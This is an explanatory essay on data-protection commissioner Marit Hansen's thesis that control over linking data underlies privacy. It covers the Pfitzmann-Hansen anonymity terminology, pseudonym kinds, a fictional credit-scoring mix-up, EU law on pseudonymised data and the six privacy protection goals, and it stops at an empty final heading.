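# Marit Hansen on linkability as the core risk of data processing

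## What linkability means and what Hansen claims for it

In computer science research on privacy, linkability is an observer's ability to tell with enough certainty whether two or more items, such as people, messages, records or actions, are related. A website operator who can tell that two visits came from the same person can link them, even without knowing the person's name. Marit Hansen, a German computer scientist and data protection commissioner, holds that control over linking underlies every privacy problem. She developed much of the vocabulary for this claim with the late Andreas Pfitzmann, a computer scientist at TU Dresden.

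Hansen has worked since 1995 at the data protection authority (ULD) of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, as she told Bachmann and Bialski in the interview *The terms of anonymity*. She took over the authority in September 2015. A speech by the state's premier, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert* (Albig, 2015), marked her arrival and her predecessor's farewell. The title page of the ULD's yearly activity report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026* (2026), still lists her as commissioner, but her time in office seems to be ending. According to ntv's *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026), a regional news item of 30 September for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein, a new state commissioner named Ambrock is due to take office soon, apparently as her successor.

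In *User-controlled identity management*, a journal article under her own name, Hansen (2008) distinguishes several notions of privacy and calls linkage control "a key concept that underlies all privacy issues". Linkage control is the power of a person or a society to set conditions on which data may be linked, by whom and for what. The word "all" makes this a strong claim, since a single privacy problem that had nothing to do with linking would refute it, but "a key concept" leaves room for other concepts. The claim concerns control, and Hansen does not treat every linkage as a harm. For example, a patient who wants a surgeon to see test results from another hospital is asking for data to be linked. Calling linkability the "core risk" of data processing therefore summarises her position but states it a little more sharply than she does.

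As a remedy, Hansen proposes software that lets people manage their own identities. It would keep a person's different contexts apart, enforce privacy policies that also govern linkability, and tell the person about linkages that might occur. She adds that it would not solve every problem.

### A vocabulary revised in public

The terms came out of a workshop on privacy-enhancing technologies (tools that build privacy protection into a system's design) in Berkeley in 2000. By then, Hansen recalled to Bachmann and Bialski, she had seen how badly lawyers and computer scientists could misunderstand each other. Even the German data protection acts defined anonymity differently. At the workshop, Europeans and Americans also disagreed about how to build networks for anonymous communication, and had no common terms for comparing their designs. Pfitzmann had definitions from his lectures, which the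 participants argued over, and he changed almost everything in them.

The paper that resulted stayed open to comment for a decade. Its first version, dated 28 July 2000, lists only Pfitzmann. Hansen, then called Marit Köhntopp, produced the second four weeks later. Version 0.33 of April 2010, *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010), credits some thirty colleagues with comments. By then, other contributors had translated the main terms into seven languages, in addition to the pair's own German version. Some of the comments changed the substance. In 2007 Sandra Steinbrecher pointed out that hiding every sender does not necessarily hide who is talking to whom. If all the messages go to one recipient, each sender knows who that recipient is. Pfitzmann and Hansen responded by restricting the relevant definition to observers who are neither sender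 nor recipient.

In July 2010 Pfitzmann and Hansen, with Tschofenig, submitted the definitions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. *Terminology for Talking about Privacy by Data Minimization* (Pfitzmann, Hansen and Tschofenig, 2010) was an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and has no force as a standard. After Pfitzmann died, Hansen told Bachmann and Bialski that one person could not continue a process in which two had argued over each word. She gave a second reason, which she said she understood only later. She now heads an authority that applies legal definitions, so any change she made to the technical ones could become political. The vocabulary is joint work and remains roughly as it was in 2010, while the 2008 thesis about linkage control is Hansen's own.

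### The definitions

Pfitzmann and Hansen start with senders who send messages to recipients over a communication network. They assume that a message's content doesn't reveal who sent it, an assumption that fits encrypted traffic better than it fits databases.

An *item of interest* is whatever someone may want to find out about: a person, a message, an action, or the fact that a particular person sent a particular message. The *attacker* is the observer whose knowledge Pfitzmann and Hansen use to judge everything else. The word is left over from security research and doesn't imply that the observer is doing anything unethical or illegal. An attacker may do nothing more than watch, and may do so lawfully; Hansen's example in the interview is law enforcement. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the attacker uses all available information and forgets nothing, and they describe the attacker's knowledge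 as a set of probabilities.

The *anonymity set* is the group of people among whom an attacker cannot single out the person concerned. Pfitzmann and Hansen jokingly call it the "usual suspects". Its size depends on what the attacker knows, so a person may be anonymous to a neighbour but identifiable to a telephone company.

In their definition, two or more items of interest (IOIs) are *linkable* when "the attacker can sufficiently distinguish whether these IOIs are related or not", and *unlinkable* when the attacker cannot. Both terms describe somebody's knowledge, so it makes no sense to call two records unlinkable without saying for whom.

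The word "sufficiently" makes linkability a matter of degree. Pfitzmann and Hansen remark that all correct personal data provide some linkability. If the slightest hint were enough, almost nothing would count as unlinkable. An analyst can instead measure how much the attacker knows and set a threshold that suits the application, though Pfitzmann and Hansen set none themselves. Two people who agree on every fact about a system may therefore disagree on whether its records are linkable, because one sets the threshold for protecting dissidents and the other for protecting loyalty card data.

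### Four senders

Pfitzmann and Hansen call two messages unlinkable if, for the attacker, the probability that they share a sender is sufficiently close to one divided by the number of senders. Suppose each of four senders is equally likely to have written either message, and knowing who wrote one gives no clue to who wrote the other. In four of the sixteen possible combinations, the same person wrote both, so the chance of a shared sender is 1/4. If the attacker then notices that both messages left the network within seconds of some third event and revises the estimate to 0.7, unlinkability has fallen. The attacker still does not know who wrote either message and is not certain that one person wrote both.

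Pfitzmann and Hansen allow the loss of unlinkability to be measured with probabilities, entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits) or "whatever is useful", but the choice can change the conclusion. The entropy of the question "same sender or not?" rises from 0.81 bits to 0.88, because 0.7 is closer to 0.5 than 0.25 is, so the attacker seems to know less than before. Entropy over the sixteen possible pairs of senders falls from 4 bits to about 3.4, which fits the fact that the attacker has learned something. The second measure is better here, and anyone who reports a figure for unlinkability should say what it measures.

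Pfitzmann and Hansen also distinguish the state of unlinkability from the *unlinkability delta*, which is the difference between what the attacker could link before watching the system and what the attacker can link afterwards. In the example, the probability rose from 0.25 to 0.7. Had it stayed at 0.25, the delta would be zero and the system would have revealed nothing. But a person can still be exposed when the delta is zero, because the attacker may have known everything about them at the outset.

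### Anonymity as a case of unlinkability

Pfitzmann and Hansen define anonymity in terms of linking. A person is anonymous with respect to an attribute, such as "having sent this message", if the person and the attribute are unlinkable. A sender is anonymous if the attacker cannot sufficiently tell whether that person and the message belong together. On this account, identifying someone means linking a person to something the person did or is. Linkability can therefore serve as the more basic notion. Hansen's thesis depends on this, because if identification were something other than linking, a theory of privacy built on linkage would miss the most familiar privacy harm.

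Pfitzmann and Hansen qualify the restatement in a footnote, where they say that unlinkability is sufficient for anonymity but not necessary. A person is anonymous if the attacker can link nothing to them, but they can also remain anonymous when some links exist. For example, if the attacker learns that Anna lives in a certain town, and everyone else in her anonymity set lives there too, the link doesn't help the attacker pick her out.

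Other links do a great deal of damage, and can do so even without a name. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 people, one record shows a trait that 200 residents share and another shows a trait that 150 share. Separately, the records leave their subjects in anonymity sets of 200 and 150. Then an attacker learns that both records concern the same person. If the second trait is as common among the 200 as in the whole town, 1.5 per cent of them have it, which leaves three candidates. The only new information is that the two records belong together. This result depends on the traits being independent. If all 150 people with the second trait also had the first, linking the records would leave 150 candidates, the same number as the second record alone.

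### Two hard cases

Pfitzmann and Hansen consider an attacker who can tell from timing alone that a series of encrypted messages belongs to one transaction, but not who is carrying it out. The messages are linkable, though their author may be as anonymous as before. The definitions allow for this because the link between messages is different from the link between a message and a person, and an attacker can have either without the other. Linkability still puts the author at risk, because once the messages are linked, identifying the author of one identifies the author of all. Each message may also add a trait of its own, as the two records in the town did. Pfitzmann and Hansen therefore say that data which can serve to link data sets deserve the same attention as personal data.

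The definition also makes two messages linkable when the attacker is certain that they come from different people, because the attacker can then distinguish "whether these IOIs are related or not". In ordinary speech, nobody would call such messages linkable. Pfitzmann and Hansen do not draw this consequence themselves, but it follows from their wording. Their benchmark supports the same reading, since with four senders a probability of zero departs from 1/4 just as 0.7 does.

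Knowing that two items do not belong together is still knowledge about people. If the attacker already knows that Anna wrote the first message, certainty that someone else wrote the second cuts the second message's anonymity set from four people to three. If there were only two possible senders, it would identify the author. A definition of linkability that left out this kind of knowledge would miss inference by elimination. Including it makes the technical term differ from the everyday one, since most worries about linkability, Hansen's included, concern items that do belong together.

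### Pseudonyms and their reuse

Few people can live with complete unlinkability, because it would rule out getting a reply to a letter or having a bank account. People therefore need identifiers. Pfitzmann and Hansen define a pseudonym as any identifier of a person other than one of the person's real names, which includes phone numbers and social security numbers.

They ask how widely others know who holds the pseudonym. The holder of a phone number may be listed in a public directory. A bank can look up the holder of an account number, but most other people cannot. Separately, they distinguish five kinds of pseudonym by how many contexts the holder uses them in.

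| Kind of pseudonym | Where the holder uses it | What an attacker can link through it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Once | Nothing beyond that transaction |
| Role-relationship | In one role, with one partner | Dealings with that partner in that role |
| Relationship | With one partner, in any role | All dealings with that partner |
| Role | In one role, with any partner | Everything done in that role |
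| Person | In many contexts | Everything done under it anywhere |

Pseudonyms range from the least linkable, such as a random transaction number in online banking, to the most linkable, such as an identity card number. Role and relationship pseudonyms both give stronger unlinkability than person pseudonyms, but Pfitzmann and Hansen do not rank the two against each other because each guards against different linkages.

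Suppose a customer's record at a bookshop contains the trait that fits 200 people in the town, and the customer's record at a pharmacy contains the trait that fits 150. If the customer uses one role pseudonym, "customer", with both shops, the shops can match the records by pseudonym and narrow the candidates to the three people who have both traits. If the customer uses a separate relationship pseudonym with each shop, the shops cannot match the records this way, and the sets stay at 200 and 150. The shops could still link the records through other shared data, such as a delivery address.

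Pfitzmann and Hansen also warn that a role-relationship pseudonym may become a person pseudonym over time if the role comprises many kinds of activity. For example, an account opened with one company for one purpose fits this description once the company has added messaging, payments and maps to it, even though the identifier has not changed.

Transaction pseudonyms would prevent all this, but a seller who uses a new name for each sale can never earn a reputation, because reputation depends on others being able to link a person's acts. Pfitzmann and Hansen concede that people do not always want maximum unlinkability. They believe that each person should decide, within the law, how far others may link his or her data.

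## Why Hansen locates privacy risk in linking

*Verkettung digitaler Identitäten* ("Linking digital identities"; Hansen, Hansen and colleagues, 2007), a study of linkage for Germany's research ministry, gives a fuller argument for Hansen's 2008 thesis about linkage control. Marit Hansen edited the study with Sebastian Meissner of the ULD. She was one of thirteen contributors, including Markus Hansen, also of the ULD, and Pfitzmann and others from Dresden, so the argument is a joint one.

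### The argument

A purchase, a postcode and a time of day reveal little separately, but someone who links them can draw conclusions that none of them would support alone. Those conclusions may be wrong even if the data are accurate. Hansen and colleagues note that a person who buys nappies may be buying them for a flatmate.

The study's English summary calls public authorities, companies and associations typical "linkage machineries". They link data to prepare and make decisions, many of them about people, and they usually have more technical and financial power than those people. To remain self-determined, people need to know which linkages exist or could exist, and they need some power to steer them, at least within a range of options they can see. Hansen and colleagues conclude that society must set conditions for linkage. They want an open debate to produce a democratic consensus on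 these conditions, which should then shape technical standards, laws and everyday practice.

In her 2008 article, Hansen calls the processing of personal data a prerequisite for taking part in the information society. On this view, people who want to take part cannot simply keep their data to themselves.

The argument is persuasive partly because Hansen and colleagues use "linking" in the widest sense, which covers collecting data, analysing them and making decisions based on the results. In this sense, any harm from a decision based on data is by definition a harm of linking. In the narrower sense of relating or merging data, linking is one of several steps in their own model of profiling, and the model can be used to ask how much of the risk comes from that step.

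### A loan application, step by step

The model has five phases, followed by the consequences for the person. Hansen and colleagues do not follow any one person through it. Karin Petersen, the loan applicant below, and her figures are fictional, but the phases and the kinds of data come from Hansen and colleagues.

**Assigning addresses.** In this model, an address is any attribute that is unique within some domain, such as a phone number or an account number. One organisation designs the address scheme, and another may hand out the addresses. The design already affects linkability. If everyone had to use an email address containing their first name, surname and provider, outsiders could easily link it to much other information about the owner. In Petersen's case, a credit agency files people by name, year of birth and postcode. It treats this combination as unique, although another Karin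 Petersen of the same age lives four streets away.

**Collecting.** Petersen states her income and rent on the application form, and the bank already has her account history. A telephone company has reported the other Petersen's unpaid bill to the agency. All of these data are accurate. They are also hard to withdraw, because everyone who has received them would have to cooperate to delete them.

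**Linking.** When the bank asks about Petersen, the agency's software finds the unpaid bill under the same name, year and postcode and adds it to her file. Hansen and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, saying that linked data need not have been related before somebody linked them. When they wrote, the German credit agency SCHUFA held data on about 59 million people. If an agency of that size mixed up one person in 10,000, it would have 5,900 wrong files.

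To build a credit score, statisticians analyse data on past borrowers to find which attributes went together with default, and give each attribute a weight. The software adds up the applicant's weighted values, and the total corresponds to a probability of default. Petersen's score would correspond to a risk of 3 per cent without the bill and 20 per cent with it. The model may be accurate, in that 20 of every 100 people with such a file do default, but the file doesn't describe Petersen.

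The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 10 per cent. German law at the time did not allow it to base such a refusal solely on automated processing, so an employee reviews the same file, with the same unpaid bill in it, and confirms the refusal.

Petersen does not get the loan. Other people may lose a job, pay more for insurance, or come under police suspicion after this kind of mistake.

The false link caused the damage here, but suppose the bill had been Petersen's own. Of every 100 people with a file like hers, 80 would have repaid, yet the bank turns all 100 away. Hansen and colleagues call a group profile "non-distributive" if its attributes apply to only some of the members, and they warn against ascribing such an attribute to each member. The harm to the 80 comes from the analysis and the bank's cut-off, and correct linking does not remove it. The bank could not have placed anybody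 in the group without linking data about them, but that makes linking a precondition of the harm rather than its source.

### Why the error is hard to trace

Hansen and colleagues list nine possible causes of a wrong decision, including false source data, someone else acting under the person's address, a weak linking algorithm, a weak model, and errors in passing data from one party to the next. Petersen would be unable to tell these causes apart, because she sees only a refusal. Each organisation involved can check its own work and find nothing wrong.

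| Organisation | What it has | Why its staff find nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone company | An unpaid bill | A customer of that name did not pay |
| Credit agency | A file that includes the bill | Name, year of birth and postcode match |
| Supplier of the scoring model | Weights based on past loans | The predictions fit borrowers as a whole |
| Bank | A risk of 20 per cent | The figure is above the bank's limit |

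Petersen had a right to learn her score and, in the view of the German supervisory authorities, the four attributes that had counted most toward it. The unpaid bill would probably have been one of them. But she could ask only if she knew the score existed. Hansen and colleagues found that lenders often did not tell applicants about scores, and that companies tended to withhold the criteria behind their profiles as trade secrets. Applicants also risked losing the contract just for objecting to the agency passing on a score.

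In an April 2008 talk, *Concepts of Privacy-Enhancing Identity Management for Privacy-Enhancing Security Technologies*, Hansen (2008) proposed a remedy. Organisations would keep a full audit trail on their servers so that errors could be found and corrected. Such a trail would lead back to the moment when the agency merged the two women's data. It would also be another detailed record about Petersen, and would itself have to be subject to conditions.

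The case also shows that an agency can link data without having linkability in the formal sense, which includes being able to tell that two items are unrelated, as Hansen and colleagues state in a footnote. The agency linked the two Petersens' data because it could not tell them apart and did not notice that it couldn't. Less linkability would not have helped Petersen. A more precise identifier, such as the full date of birth, would probably have prevented the mistake, but it would also have made everything else about her easier to link.

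### Linkage that people want

Hansen and colleagues call linkage value-neutral. They note that people learn by relating what they did to what happened next, that people come to trust others by relating past conduct to future conduct, and that societies keep registers of births and marriages. They prefer to speak of wanted and unwanted linkage, which depends on the context and on who is judging. The organisation doing the linking nearly always wants it, but some customers welcome a loyalty card for its discounts while others refuse it because of the data it produces.

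Their example of an unwanted link involves a person who is active in Alcoholics Anonymous and blogs under a pseudonym. If someone connects the pseudonym to that person, the blogger may face rejection in unrelated parts of life, because moral disapproval tends to fall on the whole person.

Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Hansen and colleagues call something a risk if the person concerned can influence it and a danger if the person cannot. Linkage beyond a person's control is therefore a danger, and control turns it into a risk. This is why they ask for control over linkage rather than its abolition.

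However, individual control cannot amount to a veto. A borrower who has defaulted would prefer that no bank found out, but the banks want to know, and so do the borrowers who pay for defaults through higher interest. Hansen and colleagues allow for this conflict by distinguishing what people want individually from what they want collectively, and by asking for individual control only within a certain range. Most real disputes are about how wide that range should be, which they leave to democratic debate. Their argument supports the need for conditions but does not establish any particular one.

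The premise about power is mostly true. The state is the clearest case, since citizens generally cannot prevent linkages that the law prescribes. Individuals therefore have the least control over the most powerful linker, and legislators must set the conditions for linking. But Hansen and colleagues also describe how private people link data about each other, in online communities or with cheap spying equipment. They note that nobody can expect such people to meet the data quality and security standards that the law imposes on companies.

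A company may analyse customer profiles to find patterns that nobody there had thought of. Hansen and colleagues observe that the exact purpose of a profile often becomes clear only after the analysis, although the customer has to consent beforehand. In such cases the company cannot properly explain the linkage when it asks for consent, even if it is willing to.

### Proving an attribute without an identity

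Hansen and colleagues propose credentials, which are digital certificates that let people prove something about themselves without saying who they are. Credentials address the worry that, if trust depends on linking, unlinkability could protect cheats. Hansen and colleagues think this technology could change society because it combines accountability with anonymity.

Hansen, Schwartz and Cooper (2008), in *Privacy and identity management*, explain how private certificates work. A provider issues a master certificate, from which the holder's software derives many private certificates. Nobody can link these to each other or to the issuing of the master certificate. The holder can use one to prove only that he or she is over 18. If the holder breaks the agreed rules, a victim can have the holder's anonymity lifted with the provider's help.

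A slide in Hansen's talk, credited to Dieter Sommer and Jan Camenisch of the European research project PRIME, applies the idea to a wine shop. The customer proves he or she is old enough and encrypts a name and address with the delivery company's public key. The shop passes on the encrypted address but cannot read it, so it knows what it sold but not to whom. Hansen, Schwartz and Cooper describe a similar division of knowledge among a seller, a delivery service and a payment service, and add that it works only if the companies agree not to share what they know.

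Credentials would help Petersen less. She could use one to prove that her salary is above a certain level without naming her employer. But the bank also wants to know that she has no unpaid debts, and whoever certified this would first have to gather information about her debts from many lenders. The certifier would then do the linking instead of the bank and its agency, and a mix-up could lead it to refuse her the certificate. Hansen also says in her talk that identity management cannot prevent monitoring by cameras or biometric sensors, or the collection of data that people disclose voluntarily. She adds that it can make an organisation's unfavourable terms visible but cannot improve them.

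### Harm from a single fact

If a hospital employee leaks one patient's diagnosis, the patient suffers even though nobody has merged any databases. Hansen, Schwartz and Cooper's definition of linkability covers this case because it includes the possibility of linking data to an individual. The leak does harm because its readers know whose diagnosis it is, and it would embarrass no one if nobody could connect it with a patient.

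The reply is sound, but it relies on a very broad concept of linkability. Hansen, Schwartz and Cooper name two core concerns, linkability and *observability*, which is the possibility that others will gain information. The leak looks like a case of observability, because outsiders saw a file that they should not have seen. It can also count as linkability, since the outsiders can now link the patient to the illness. But that description does little to help the hospital, which needs to lock up its files. Keeping the patient's contexts apart would not have stopped the employee. In the same year, then, Hansen writing alone said that linkage control underlies all privacy issues, and with Schwartz and Cooper she named observability as a core concern alongside linkability. The two positions are consistent if controlling linkage includes controlling who may observe.

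Hansen and colleagues stretch the concept further when they treat a stranger's telephone call as an intrusion into privacy and find the linkage in the caller's ability to relate the number to a voice. Surely the interruption is what disturbs the person, and it would be the same if the caller hung up before anyone answered.

If profiles, leaks and nuisance calls are all linkages, the term "linkage" does not help decide which to deal with first. The amount of data is not a reliable guide either. According to Hansen, Schwartz and Cooper, a system that stores one fingerprint can be more invasive than one that stores a credit history. They add that extra data sometimes protect people. For example, a company that knows a customer's habits can notice when a thief uses the customer's card in an unfamiliar country.

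Hansen and colleagues set out sixteen scales for rating an attribute, such as changing or stable, used once or often, and trivial or sensitive, which could help rank privacy risks. A face, for example, stays much the same for years, cannot be passed on to anyone else, and reveals its owner's approximate age. A fingerprint is similarly stable, which helps explain why it can outrank a credit history. But the scales have no weights, and many of the ratings depend on circumstances. Only some scales, such as stability and reuse, concern how useful an attribute is for linking, while sensitivity concerns what other people may do once they know it. Linkability is thus a good guide to where privacy risks arise, but ranking them requires a separate judgement about consequences.

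### Wider than data protection law

European data protection law applies to personal data. Hansen and colleagues hold that the control of linkage is a wider concept, for two reasons. First, anonymous profiles can be used to discriminate against people. For example, an online shop might sort its visitors by their clicks into "fast clickers" and "basket abandoners" and quote them different prices without knowing their names. Second, data that nobody can connect with a person today may become identifiable later through new algorithms, more computing power or additional data.

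Whether the law covers such data depends partly on whether data are personal for everyone as soon as someone can identify the person, or only for those who can identify that person. Lawyers have long disputed this. In 2007, Hansen and colleagues read the statutes in the second, "relative" way and wrote that the data are not personal in the legal sense for a third party who cannot identify the person.

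The Court of Justice of the EU addressed the question in its September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. The comments carried codes that only the Board could match with names. Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) reports that the Court held such pseudonymised data are not personal in every case. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), this means that data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the person. The Board could still identify the people who commented, and the Court assessed its duty to inform them from the Board's position, not Deloitte's.

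The relative approach and linkability both depend on what a particular observer can find out, but Hansen and colleagues drew a different lesson from this. Suppose the credit agency replaces Petersen's name with a code and sends her file to a company that builds scoring models. If that company cannot identify her, the data are not personal in its hands. It can still link all the records that carry her code and use them to set the weights that banks will use to judge her and others. The agency and the bank remain bound by data protection law, but the company may not be. Hansen and colleagues would still consider its work linkage that should be subject to conditions.

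There is a case for the narrower legal rule. A company that cannot identify people cannot easily inform them or answer their requests, and it has more reason to use pseudonyms if doing so reduces its legal duties. Lawmakers who regulated every linkage would also have to define which ones are harmless, and they could not do that from the concept of linkability alone.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), relying mainly on the SRB judgment. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. In a joint press release, they said it would "significantly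 narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, they also consider it a selective use of a single element of the judgment. Hansen does not seem to have commented publicly on the judgment or the proposal.

The member states have since sided with the critics on this point. They announced their negotiating position on 21 October in a Council of the EU press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. Negotiations there have paused because of a split within the largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. Until Parliament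 and Council agree on a text, the existing definition stays in force, and courts will read it in light of the SRB judgment.

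## Unlinkability as a design goal

In their 2007 study, Hansen and colleagues wanted the conditions society sets for linking data to shape technical standards as well as laws. This requires a form of unlinkability that engineers can build and inspectors can check. From 2009, German data protection specialists developed one by borrowing from information security the idea of a *protection goal*, a property that a system should have. Specialists use protection goals to find risks and choose safeguards.

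Security specialists have worked with the goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability since the early 1980s. Early attempts to add privacy to these goals had little success. In *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems*, Zwingelberg and Hansen (2012) write that the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer security, had a "Privacy Class" by 1999. The class had four parts, including unlinkability, but it never gained the standing of the classic goals.

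### The making of the six goals

Pfitzmann and Martin Rost, a colleague of Hansen's at the ULD, laid the groundwork in a 2009 article, and Rost developed their scheme further in *Die Neuen Schutzziele* (2010). At the time, the data protection acts of seven German states listed the same goals: the security goals plus authenticity, auditability and transparency. Rost found the list unsystematic. He equated authenticity with integrity and auditability with transparency, and objected that such lists kept growing because nobody had a rule for when to stop. He also noticed that confidentiality and availability both contradict and complement each other.

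The later scheme consists of three such pairs. Hansen, Jensen and Rost (2015), in *Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering*, define them roughly as follows.

| Goal | Property | Opposing goal | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised parties cannot get at the data | Availability | Access is always possible, in time and in a usable form |
| Integrity | Nobody can change the data unnoticed or without authority | Intervenability | People can step into current or planned processing |
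| Unlinkability | Nobody can link data across domains | Transparency | People can understand and reconstruct all processing at any time |

A complete, unalterable archive serves integrity, for example, but a person with a right to have an entry erased needs intervenability.

Rost also had a practical motive. He quoted an official's estimate that a company in North Rhine-Westphalia could expect one data protection inspection in a thousand years. If goals came with standard, testable measures, software could do much of the checking.

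In March 2010 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, asked lawmakers to adopt all six goals. Its paper *Ein modernes Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert* (2010) describes unlinkability as the technical safeguard for purpose limitation, the rule that organisations may use personal data only for the purpose they collected it for. Hansen helped bring the goals to international readers through the 2012 paper with Harald Zwingelberg and the 2015 paper with Meiko Jensen and Rost.

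### One word, several definitions

In the terminology paper, two items are unlinkable if an attacker cannot sufficiently tell whether they are related. Rost's 2010 definition requires organisations to set up their procedures so that using data for an undeclared purpose is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but it does not mention linking. Zwingelberg and Hansen combine the two ideas. They require that data be unlinkable to any other privacy-relevant data "outside of the domain", or at least that linking them take disproportionate effort. Hansen, Jensen and Rost drop the clause about effort and say that data cannot be linked across domains, which they describe as "constituted by a common purpose and context".

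Suppose a hospital keeps treatment records for its patients and payment records for its staff canteen, under separate numbers. Some employees are also patients.

| Situation | Pfitzmann and Hansen | Zwingelberg and Hansen | Hansen, Jensen and Rost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor can tell that an X-ray and a blood test belong to one patient | Linkable for the doctor | No breach, same domain | No breach, same domain |
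| An administrator could match canteen payments to patients with a week's work | Linkable for the administrator | Depends on whether a week is disproportionate | Breach |
| An administrator thinks it 70 per cent likely that a payment and a treatment concern one person | Less unlinkable, by a measurable amount | No clear answer | No clear answer |

The later definitions suit the hospital better in the first situation, since the doctor should be able to connect the two results. They also cover more, because Zwingelberg and Hansen include every way of separating data from people, such as anonymising the data, erasing it or never having it. This makes unlinkability the key element of data minimisation. Unlinkability also supports purpose limitation, and they relate it to the separation of powers, which would be at risk if a tax office and the police pooled their files.

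Pfitzmann and Hansen's definition makes it possible to calculate a loss of unlinkability, but the two later definitions are less precise. Neither names an observer or allows for degrees of certainty, so neither supports such a calculation. Hansen, Jensen and Rost also merge terms that Pfitzmann and Hansen kept separate. They list undetectability and unobservability as other words for unlinkability, and data minimisation under both unlinkability and confidentiality.

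A more serious weakness is that the 2015 definition depends on where the domain ends, and an organisation can widen the domain by describing its purpose broadly. If the hospital declared the single purpose of "looking after people on our premises", it could argue that the canteen and the wards form one domain. A merged file on each employee would then satisfy the definition, although the records would be fully linkable in Pfitzmann and Hansen's sense. A court might reject such a vague purpose, but then the employees' protection would come from the law rather than from the design goal.

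### One national number or many pseudonyms

Identity cards are a hard case for unlinkability because their purpose is to link people to their names. Zwingelberg and Hansen accept this link as far as identification requires it, and ask how to prevent the card from creating other links.

They found that European countries had made different choices. Swedish and Estonian electronic IDs contained the national personal number, which both authorities and companies used. Finland and Denmark had introduced a separate, derived number for the purpose. Germany had so far avoided a number used across domains, and its card contained only a serial number, but its federal data protection commissioner was worried about the growing use of a tax number introduced in 2008.

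Suppose a woman deals with twenty organisations, five each in health, public administration, banking and retail. If they all store her national number, any two can use it to match their records, which makes 190 possible pairs. If her card instead gives each sector a different pseudonym, only organisations in the same sector can match records this way, which leaves 40 pairs. If each organisation gets its own pseudonym, no pairs remain. A single number also makes identity fraud worse, because a thief who misuses it can affect several areas of her life at once.

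These figures include only matches made through the identifier. As Zwingelberg and Hansen point out, a name and date of birth are often enough to merge databases. Pseudonyms therefore achieve little unless the organisations also do without those details, and many of them could. A wine shop could ask only for proof of age, and a town library only for proof of residence. The German card allowed its holder to authenticate anonymously or under a pseudonym derived from a key on the card, while the Estonian system always transferred the complete certificate.

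However, a card that supplies only true data stops users from making up answers, a common defence against the many websites that ask for more than they need. Germany dealt with this by requiring a service to obtain a certificate before it could read data from the card. A government authority issued the certificate only after checking that the service needed the data for its stated purpose. The protection depended on officials who were willing to refuse certificates, as well as on cryptography.

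Too little linkability can also be a nuisance. When a German card was replaced, its pseudonyms changed, and the holder could no longer prove to a service that she was the same customer as before. Zwingelberg and Hansen want holders to be able to link their old and new cards themselves. The EU's digital identity wallet involves similar choices, and the Datenschutzkonferenz (2026) discussed its progress in March.

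### Accounting for data without exposing them

If the woman with twenty organisations wants to know who has received which data about her, somebody or something has to keep a list that links all the pseudonyms her card kept separate. Hansen, Jensen and Rost show this conflict between unlinkability and transparency at its extreme, where complete unlinkability would mean no linkable data and no disclosure of the process, and complete transparency would mean full linkability.

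Zwingelberg and Hansen would balance the two by letting only authorised people link the data. They describe a history function that stores the list on the holder's card or in her own software, where only she can read it. She can keep work and private entries apart, delete entries or switch the function off. They also consider that someone might force her to hand the list over. The software might then have to blur the entries or make them deniable, which would somewhat reduce their integrity.

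This is a good solution for data that people hand over themselves. It would have done less for Karin Petersen, the fictional loan applicant. Her history would show what she had told the bank but not the mix-up at the credit agency. Finding the mix-up would take an audit trail like the one Hansen proposed in 2008. Rules on access can limit who reads the trail, but they protect Petersen through confidentiality rather than unlinkability, because the auditor must still be able to link the records.

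Zwingelberg and Hansen say that such trade-offs must be settled case by case, depending on the sensitivity of the data, the likely attacker, older components of the system and legal obligations. They call for research on how to do this.

### Whether unlinkability is still central

In her talk *Protection Goals for Privacy Auditing and Privacy Engineering*, Hansen (2015) says that data protection by design can be achieved by applying "all six" goals. Unlinkability has no priority among them, and transparency can hardly be derived from it because the two goals are opposed.

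But Hansen's 2008 thesis was about *control* over linking. People who want such control need to know what is being linked, keep some data apart, and step in when something goes wrong. Transparency, unlinkability and intervenability meet these three needs, so together they fit the thesis better than unlinkability alone, though Zwingelberg and Hansen do not derive the goals this way. The security goals fit less well. If a hospital loses a patient's allergy record, availability has failed, and it is hard to see what control over linking adds to that explanation. Hansen could reply that this is a security problem, not a privacy problem.

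Engineers have given unlinkability more attention than intervenability. Hansen explains that intervenability is hard to formalise and measure, and that it often cannot be achieved within the IT system alone. It also needs a running system with clear responsibilities, which a research prototype lacks. Researchers have proposed many more techniques for data minimisation than for intervenability. Unlinkability may therefore be prominent in computer science partly because it is easier to study.

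Zwingelberg and Hansen stress that none of the goals determines whether processing is lawful. A government register of citizens' religions might be illegal even if it were kept strictly separate from other files and had complete logs and an efficient office for corrections. In the auditing procedure that Hansen presents, the auditor therefore examines the purposes, the legal basis and the competing interests before specifying any goals. She also warns against treating a violation of a basic right like a business risk that a company may insure against or accept.

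The 2015 version of unlinkability requires this order because its domains depend on purposes, and the law determines which purposes are legitimate. An engineer can apply Pfitzmann and Hansen's definition without asking a lawyer, but drawing the boundaries between domains requires some legal judgement.

### Adoption by lawmakers and authorities

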